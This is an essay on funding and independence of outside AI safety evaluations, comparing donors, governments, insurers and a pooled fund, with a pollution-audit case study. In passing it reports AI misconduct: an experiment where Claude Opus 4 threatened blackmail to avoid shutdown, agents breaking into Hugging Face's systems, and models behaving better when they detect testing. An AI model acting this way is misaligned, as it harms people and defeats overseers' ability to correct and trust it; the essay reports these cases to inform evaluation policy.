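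Members of Congress Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It was still a bill in October. Under it, licensed organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, so the checks would cover harms to people who never bought the product. Freedman and Hadfield praise the bill for creating a market in verification, though Freedman is not impartial, because his organisation, Fathom, helped draft it.

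Licensing determines which organisations may check safety claims, but in a market the developer is normally the customer, so it would probably choose among the licensed organisations and pay the one it chose. Licensing can stop developers from favouring the most lenient checkers only if the government regularly tests the checkers' work and withdraws licences from those that miss too much.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives companies the most freedom, because the one-page document does not specify how the promised reviews should work. Each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate payment terms. OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the pledge. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could narrow the next assessment or commission no more.

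### A common fund

Under the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, companies would still pay for the checks but would no longer choose who does them. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve testing methods. It would move assessors to another company after a fixed period, because working with one company for a long time can also make them dependent on it.

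They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. These measures matter because a developer that could not cut an assessor's fee might still put pressure on it by delaying its access to a model or giving it incomplete records.

The proposed contributions are modest. Even the largest, about $50 million a year, would be a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in building evaluation capacity. Cost is therefore not the main obstacle. Developers would have to give up the influence they can have over the timing and scope of the work when they pay evaluators directly. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also leave after a bad report, and the remaining members would keep paying while competing against it. A levy set by law would prevent this, but the fund would then depend on a government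 to collect the money and protect the fund's independence.

### Losses that no buyer would bear

A buyer will pay for a check up to the amount it expects the check to save it. The buyer would bear most of the harm from a faulty invoice system, but may bear very little of the harm from a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that a $10 million check would halve that chance. The check would reduce total expected losses by $50 million a year. But the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, its insurer has capped the policy at $1 billion, and each of 100 business customers would lose $20 million, so the check would reduce their combined expected losses by at most $6.5 million a year.

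| Who might pay | Most it could lose | Value of the check to it |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $50 million |
| The developer | $10 billion | $5 million |
| The insurer | $1 billion | $500,000 |
| All 100 customers together | $2 billion | $1 million |

No single buyer would pay the check's $10 million price, although the check is worth five times that. Even together, the developer, the insurer and all the customers would pay at most $6.5 million. Better coordination among buyers cannot make up the difference, because most of the damage falls on people who are not buyers. A pooled fund would cover the full price only if a rule set members' contributions, for example as a share of capital spending, instead of members contributing what they thought the checks were worth to them.

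Insurers have good reason to cap their policies. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will be between about $80 million and $120 million in roughly 95 years out of 100. Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw makes them all fail together. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when they fail. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI is harder to insure than cars because its risks are systemic and global.

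One proposal is stronger liability laws, which would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, even full liability would put only the developer's $10 billion in assets at stake. Compulsory insurance could raise that total, but the insurer would need a reliable estimate of the risk before selling cover. Freedman and Hadfield note that insurers have no trusted outside assessments to base one on. Insurers need good checks before they can price the risk, but developers have less reason to buy checks until insurers reward them with lower premiums. It would be sensible for donors to pay for checks until insurers have enough results to set prices.

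The best evidence against this pessimistic calculation is that Anthropic and OpenAI are willing to pay for tests of catastrophic risks. They evidently care, for reasons of reputation and politics, about harms beyond those a court could make them pay for. But the rush to hire evaluators came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after politicians began to demand outside checks. It may fade as public attention does. Donors can reasonably leave the testing of invoice software to the firms that use it, but if they fund checks for catastrophic risks, they should not count on customers to take over the cost.

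## The case for government institutes as the checkers

Taxpayers would bear much of the loss from an AI disaster, so they have good reason to pay for checks that developers, insurers and customers would not buy. Taxes also spread the cost over nearly everyone who benefits. Some people want government institutes to carry out the checks as well. If they are right, donors should spend their money on something else.

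Officials who test a model earn the same salary whether or not the company releases it, and the company cannot punish them by giving next year's contract to a rival. They may also have access to classified information. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A tester without it might flag textbook chemistry as dangerous, or approve an answer that contains the one detail a weapon-maker lacked. AISI has national security leaders on its advisory board and staff who came from the national security community. The American institute is a less clear example, because the US Department of Commerce assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations.

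Governments also answer to voters. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took questions about AI from a committee of MPs. The trustees of a foundation that stopped paying for a check would not normally have to explain their decision to anyone. Only a government can legally require companies to open their models to testers, while a nonprofit such as METR needs their consent.

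### Three public bodies

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its existing budget. AISI tests leading models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a duty to accept it.

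AISI's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is a maximum, since Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the wording as "up to" $10 million. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, because the center can also spend part of a government loan, but estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the congressman who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Like AISI, CAISSI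 relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain models for evaluation, order developers to reduce a risk, and fine them. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion.

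The Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. It has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which would bring those two teams to 110 people if they received every post. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

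### Asking for access and ordering it

Compulsory access matters most when a developer expects a bad result and would refuse a voluntary test. An institute that publicly complains about a refusal may also get less access next time. AISI and CAISI therefore have the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers, even though no developer pays their salaries.

The EU's rules don't let developers refuse. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office will know what to ask for. They had already given the Commission information and held technical discussions with it during the year before its enforcement powers began. In August, answering information requests and, where necessary, giving access to models became mandatory, as Commissioner Virkkunen explained in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European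 Commission’s AI Office*.

A legal order alone does not produce a good test. A company can hand over exactly what the order lists and leave the inspectors to find the weak points themselves, while a company that wants help might show them the part of the model that worries its engineers. Inspectors who know little about a system will also struggle to write a precise order. The ideal is probably a friendly working relationship in which both sides know the inspector could resort to an order.

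Public knowledge of which companies refuse testing could partly substitute for a law. Suppose an institute asks ten developers for access and publishes the names of the seven that agree. Journalists and customers will ask what the other three have to hide, so most developers would rather take the test than join them. This pressure depends on outsiders knowing whom the institute asked. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to break-ins by AI agents a few weeks earlier. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when *White House framework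 for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared in September. A company could refuse such a test without the public noticing.

### What government tests have found

The AI Security Institute doesn't need anyone's consent to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. When it compared the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models, it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

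A developer might claim that limiting who can use its model keeps dangerous hacking skills away from criminals. AISI's figures imply that this restriction would give defenders roughly half a year before criminals could download a similar model. The estimate comes from tests, and models with equal scores may not be equally successful against a real, defended network. But no single developer had much reason to pay for this comparison, and readers would have distrusted it if one of the companies had published it about its rivals.

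CAISSI has worked with a private company, Scale AI, on a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the new questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

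Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering an ambiguous question is not always a failure, since most people who ask how to make a protein have honest reasons. Still, a developer that tested its safeguards only with blunt requests would have missed this. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

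AISI also advises ministers. In a letter published at Burnham's request, it said that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes Burnham's reading of AISI's conclusion, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although AISI remained "highly uncertain". Such a letter is expert judgement and does not test any one company's claim, but it gives ministers grounds to doubt a developer who says that today's methods will keep working.

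### When the government changes its mind

The chain of command that gives voters some control over an institute also gives politicians control. When the US AI Safety Institute was renamed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The renamed center's duties included acting as industry's main point of contact within the government. It still had to test for security risks, but a body that also has to help an industry may find it awkward to embarrass a company.

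The center's position weakened further in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has filled in since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials then told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though AP gives no case of this happening.

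Others expect the move to help, because officials close to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since a center with $10 million a year and no permanent head was not very independent in practice anyway. But a larger budget would do little for public trust if White House staff could decide which results to release. The Senate Commerce Committee's bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on the center, and a basis in law would make it harder for one administration to redirect the center. The bill places the center under voluntary standards, though, so developers could apparently still refuse its checks.

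Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, in early 2025. The institute's first grant programme under the new name concentrated on national security and the misuse of AI. But since the change it has also written a letter about humans losing control of AI, which suggests that its interests have not narrowed to national security and crime, and its budget has grown. A new name is therefore weak evidence that an institute has become a worse checker. The American changes in leadership, reporting and publication are much better grounds for concern.

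### Hiring, industry money and national champions

Public institutes have to recruit people whom AI companies also want. AISI has done this well. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI, by contrast, has lost staff. AISI's success suggests that a large budget and a clear purpose can make up for some of the difference in pay, although its senior researchers could return to industry. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This would reduce conflicts of interest but slow hiring.

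A government can have its own commercial interest in AI companies, because ministers want them to invest and create jobs in the country. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a single package that pays for protection against AI's risks and supports British AI firms. Officials could find it harder to publish a damaging report about a company that their government was trying to attract or hoped to make a national champion.

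Developers also help fund British government programmes. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, through which AISI supports research on making AI behave as intended, and Microsoft contributed too. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the project's total at over £27 million, so OpenAI's share was about a fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. None of this pays for AISI's tests of those companies, but METR, a nonprofit, has a stricter rule and refuses money from AI companies for any purpose.

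Several governments checking the same model would offer some protection. Britain has less at stake in OpenAI's success than the United States does, though it may want OpenAI to open offices in London. Both countries belong to an international network of institutes, along with the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If an American institute praised an American model and a Japanese one found a serious fault in it, readers would at least know there was something to investigate. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help smaller institutes run such tests, but they would then share AISI's methods and perhaps its mistakes.

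### Results that stay secret

CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Like developers, government institutes have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers. They may also want to keep their test questions out of models' training data.

These reasons justify leaving out details, but not withholding everything. The Canadian member of the international network argues for what it calls "selective disclosure", as summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related data and insights into getting round safeguards. Readers could then see what a finding covered, even if they could not repeat the test.

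A secret check is more useful to a government than to a donor, because a government can act on it. If the AI Office found a serious fault, it could order the developer to fix it without telling the public how the fault worked. A nonprofit barred from publishing its findings could not order a fix, and neither could CAISI. An institute that cannot compel a company and does not publish depends on the company to cooperate or on another part of government to act.

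### Private auditors with a public overseer

Brundage's think tank, AVERI, wants private organisations to carry out most checks and a public-interest body to supervise them. Brundage and colleagues argue that the world should not rely "entirely on governments" for the skill, staff and speed the work needs. A commercial or nonprofit auditor can hire a specialist in a week, while the AI Office has to wait for next year's EU budget. One politician would also find it harder to silence several auditors.

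The supervisor would be an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be a nonprofit so it could adapt quickly, but the government would have the final say on its standards. The supervisor could revoke the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for lenient auditors.

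This arrangement limits the damage that a hostile government could do. To soften the findings about one company, officials would have to change the standards for every company, which is easier to notice than a phone call about one report. A government that wanted weak audits could still approve weak standards. Public officials would still be needed to judge weapons claims when private auditors lack the necessary secret knowledge, which they may, and to give auditors legal backing if a developer refuses access. California's new laws on verification organisations and AI auditors take a broadly similar approach.

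### Government and philanthropy compared

| | Government institutes | Checkers that donors fund |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The EU can compel it. Britain and the US rely on consent. Some institutes can draw on classified knowledge. | They rely on consent, except where a model is open to everyone. |
| Independence | No developer pays for the tests, but ministers may direct the work or favour national firms. | No developer or minister need be involved, but donors have interests too. |
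| Speed | New posts and powers often wait for budgets and laws. | A donor can decide within weeks, if the evaluator can find staff. |
| Continuity | Funding can last for years, but an election or a new minister can change the purpose. | Funding can end whenever a donor loses interest. |
| Publication | Officials may withhold results for security or political reasons. | Evaluators can publish freely unless a contract with the developer prevents it. |

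METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what CAISI gets in a year and not far short of AISI's annual budget. Philanthropy could therefore pay for much of the checking that the American government does not fund. But money would not give donors the AI Office's power to order a company to hand over its model.

Having both government and donors pay for checks also protects against losing one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government institute has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its funding or its freedom to publish, and a donor-funded evaluator has a 15 per cent chance. The institute would get through five years without such a loss with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the evaluator with probability 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (0.41 × 0.56), or about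 77 per cent. The advantage shrinks if the same event could stop both. For example, where access depends on a developer's consent, the developer could stop both by refusing access to all outsiders.

### Where the two combine

Public and private money already mix in this work. The British and American institutes have used tests that Open Philanthropy paid for, so a donor's grants improved the governments' checks. AISI in turn supports outside researchers through its £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The international network has written guidance for third-party evaluators on how to choose tests, make scores comparable and get the best performance out of a model.

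Governments can also have someone else run the tests. Under Scale AI's 2025 agreement with the American institute, as the company described it, the government helps create the tests and independent bodies run them, so the government does not have to build a costly testing operation of its own. Such an arrangement can easily favour developers. Under this one, they could take the test with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government. A donor that paid for the testing instead could make publication a condition of the grant, although a developer could still refuse to take part.

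Which checks a donor should leave to governments depends on the country and the claim. Governments are better placed to check whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, and a donor who tried to copy AISI's work on this would probably waste money. The case for leaving checks to the government is much weaker in the United States, where the government institute is small and has stopped publishing. A donor there could pay for published tests of open-weight models and of products already on sale, because these tests don't need permission from the developer or the government.

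## The case that outside checking gives false comfort

Some critics think outside checks make AI companies look more trustworthy than they are, and will keep doing so for as long as companies can ignore the results. They therefore doubt that the checks are worth having, an assumption shared by people who want donors, customers or governments to pay for them. If the critics are right, donors should not fund more evaluators or replications for now. The money would do more good in campaigns for binding rules, legal protection for employees who report dangers, or safety research that nobody else pays for.

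### Checks without consequences

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, makes the argument most bluntly. The adviser starts from Apollo Research's explanation of how its evaluations were supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits, and would require action when an audit found something worrying. The adviser replies that no such regulations exist and that, to their knowledge, "no company was ever forced in any way as the result of external Evaluations".

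The adviser also thinks evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so a company should have to prove its work safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let the company continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The company gets free testing and good publicity, and in the adviser's experience people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that there is no hurry.

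Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* how evaluators publish alarming results about models that companies then release anyway. He worries that this is "getting everyone used to not reacting to eval results". When no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm. Leicht still considers evaluations central to safety policy, but he wants each one to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits.

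Other industries have had audits that changed little. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu use "audit-washing" for audits that let a company claim credit without doing the work. Google once submitted an outside privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against several of its services during the same period. Facebook's civil rights audit is a harder case for people who think independence is the answer. The auditors' final report, made public in July 2020, was scathing. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not "every change they call for", and nobody could make it do more. A payer with no stake in the result would not have helped, because the auditors had already told the truth.

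The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that audits "run the risk of entrenching power within the tech industry". Companies can treat an audit as a business expense, while a ban may force them to change. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) agree that current auditing "can be actively harmful", but they prefer external audits to internal ones and want credible standards for them.

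Part of this case is out of date. Commenters on the ControlAI essay pointed out that the EU, New York and California had passed AI laws. If an outsider finds a risk, the EU's AI Office can now order the developer to reduce it.

Evaluators can also report when a developer refuses or narrows a check, as SecureBio did when OpenAI gave it four days instead of five. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November, Mother Jones objected within a day, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that OpenAI could often approve the assessors' team members and choose which staff they spoke to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the assessments but said they fell well short of what Sam Altman had promised. Anyone who followed the news would have taken little false comfort from the announcement, though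 a busy politician may remember only that OpenAI had an independent assessment.

Evaluators cannot report a gap they don't know about, and they often depend on employees to point it out. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues "are afraid to speak". Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make every check at the company less reliable. Paying for legal help for such employees might improve the checks more than hiring another evaluator.

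How companies and politicians use the checks would be good evidence in this dispute. If they cite outside evaluations when arguing against binding rules, or if releases go ahead unchanged after damning reports, the critics are right. Fixes and delays after bad reports would count against the critics. Developers have fixed problems that the British and American institutes found, but they were willing to make those fixes.

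### What a clean result is worth

Even a check that a developer had to obey would be of limited use if the test was poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said in the NPR report carried by WFAE that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said in the same report that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI. Testing several AI agents working together adds many more sources of variation.

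In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify two assumptions behind many arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model cannot cause harm with an ability it does not show in tests. The other is that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous ability develops. Both may be false. Safety claims usually concern the most a model can do, but tests show only the least, because a model that fails a task may only have needed a better prompt or better tools.

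Companies have relied on low scores as evidence of safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (2025) describes the reasoning that a model that does badly in a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. LAB-Bench, one of the tests that Open Philanthropy funded, came out in July 2024, and any comfort from low scores on one part of it lasted about two months. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on that part, which tests correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 per cent that human experts managed with internet access.

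Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, the year's best-known AI accident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside companies. It was preparing to offer that service, but it was also admitting that a common type of test in its own field would have missed the problem.

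Weak tests can cause needless alarm too. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025), AISI found that many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being switched off. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's milder options, which they defended as a way to show people what the risks look like. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real research. Naam blames the habit of testing models on tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

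Whether a weak test does harm depends partly on what people would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards does society 100 units of damage, which safeguards costing 5 units would prevent. A test detects the ability 60 per cent of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9 per cent. The expected damage is therefore about 9 units, so the safeguards are still worth adding.

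| What people do | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards without testing | 5 |
| Test, and add safeguards whatever the result | 5 |
| Test, and skip safeguards after a clean result | 8.6 |
| Release with neither a test nor safeguards | 20 |

If society would otherwise insist on safeguards, misreading the test adds 3.6 units to the average cost. If companies would otherwise release the model with neither a test nor safeguards, even a misread test lowers the average cost by 11.4 units. The ControlAI adviser wants caution to be the default, which would make a weak test dangerous. But in most countries a company can still release a model without convincing any outsider that it is safe, which supports the defenders of outside checks for now. If the test found the ability 90 per cent of the time, people could sensibly skip the safeguards after a clean result, and the average cost would fall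 to 2.9 units.

David Manheim, lead author of the paper on audit standards, lists many faults in current tests but still argues for testing in a post titled *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. Mallen, despite his doubts, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. AISI says openly that its tests do not certify any system as safe. Such warnings help only if they reach the people who act on the results, and a headline or a company's summary can easily leave them out.

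Records of real incidents would be the best guide to whether test results hold in real use. If models that do well in outside tests later cause fewer serious incidents than similarly used models that do badly, the tests are measuring something real. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison, so researchers would have to count near misses, many of which only the developers know about.

### What evaluators would otherwise do

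In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team of six from METR the kind of access its employees have. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He said that in the security audits he has seen, two people find real faults in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand, who owns another security company, called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

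AI has not yet removed the shortage of skilled people. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR later asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

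Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. If the field has 300 evaluators, two such assessments a year at each of five companies would occupy 20 of them full-time, which seems manageable. But if Krell is right that each company needs a permanent team, five teams of 30 would take half the field. A small check may therefore be too limited to trust, while a thorough one would occupy people who could be studying how AI systems interact or how to design them to be safe from the start.

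*What's the deal with evals*, a short forum post that invites readers to prove it wrong, complains that funders seem "particularly enchanted with evals". Neither it nor the ControlAI essay estimates how much research is lost as a result. The loss is smaller if the evaluators would otherwise have worked for AI companies, which compete with METR for the same people.

Checking also trains people and develops methods that a future law would need. Several commenters told the ControlAI adviser that legislators will struggle to require a test that nobody knows how to run. One compared evaluations with the early American rules on medicines, which a stricter law later built on. Since 1938, makers have had to show that new drugs are safe, but Congress did not require proof that the drugs work until 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster.

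This defence would be stronger if new laws adopted the evaluators' methods and the people they trained stayed in public-interest work. The ControlAI adviser notes that two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, which sells its tools to developers, but two people are a small sample. A donor could ask evaluators where all their former staff went, and ask new recruits what job they would have taken instead.

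### Tests that help developers build stronger models

A developer improves a model by trying changes and keeping the ones that raise its scores. It can therefore end up using a good test of a dangerous ability to improve that ability, even if the test's designers meant it as a warning. Leicht adds that a frightening result is good advertising, since OpenAI's claim to be approaching human-level AI sounds more convincing when outsiders report that its models can scheme and plan. He warns that "striking capability results can boost the development of potentially unsafe models".

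Thorough checks can also uncover methods that competitors would like to copy. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic had removed much of the detail from the report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material would have endangered the public and how much would only have helped Anthropic's competitors.

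Yet outsiders learned something from the report that Anthropic's staff were in a much better position to know. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, although he thought they should have expected it already. Developers have their own large testing teams, so an outside test usually teaches them less than it teaches everyone else.

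A donor can reduce the risk by choosing tests that are less useful for training. The training method behind many recent gains works best when a computer can mark the answers, as in coding and mathematics, so published problems of this kind are the most useful tests to a developer. Questions that stay private, tests that need a human judge, and attacks on a model's safeguards offer much less to train on.

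Comparing scores could show how much outside tests steer development. If models improve on a published test but not on a similar private one, developers have probably trained for the test without making the models much more capable. If models improve on both, and faster than in comparable areas where no outsider has published a test, the critics have a serious point.

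## Does the payer change what a checker finds?

People who want donors to pay for checks assume that a checker reports differently when the company it checks is paying. AI evaluation is too new to offer much evidence, but factories and drug companies have paid for tests of their own products and emissions for decades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that comes closest to a direct test.

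### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules look strict. Each audit team needs four qualified members, the regulator recertifies the team every two years, and an audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who files false figures can lose its licence.

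Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The low prices also suggested this. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

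The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half at random to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Each factory in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the factory had no say over the fee. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose figures came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

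Towards the end, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what a second team found at the same factory.

| Readings at or below the legal limit | Auditors reported | Back-checkers found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

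On these figures, auditors under the old system passed at least 65 per cent of the readings that broke the limit. Under the new system the figure is about 14 per cent. Day-to-day variation in a factory's pollution explains some of the disagreement, but it would not make readings cluster just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, factory-paid auditors placed 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range, and 59 per cent above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

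In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical safety claims, readers who saw only the developer's report faced a 20 per cent chance that a claim was false. A checker that confirmed 65 per cent of the false claims it received would lower that chance only to 15 per cent, while one that confirmed 14 per cent would lower it to about 4 per cent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system. The difference was therefore not simply a result of better auditors signing up for the better-paid work.

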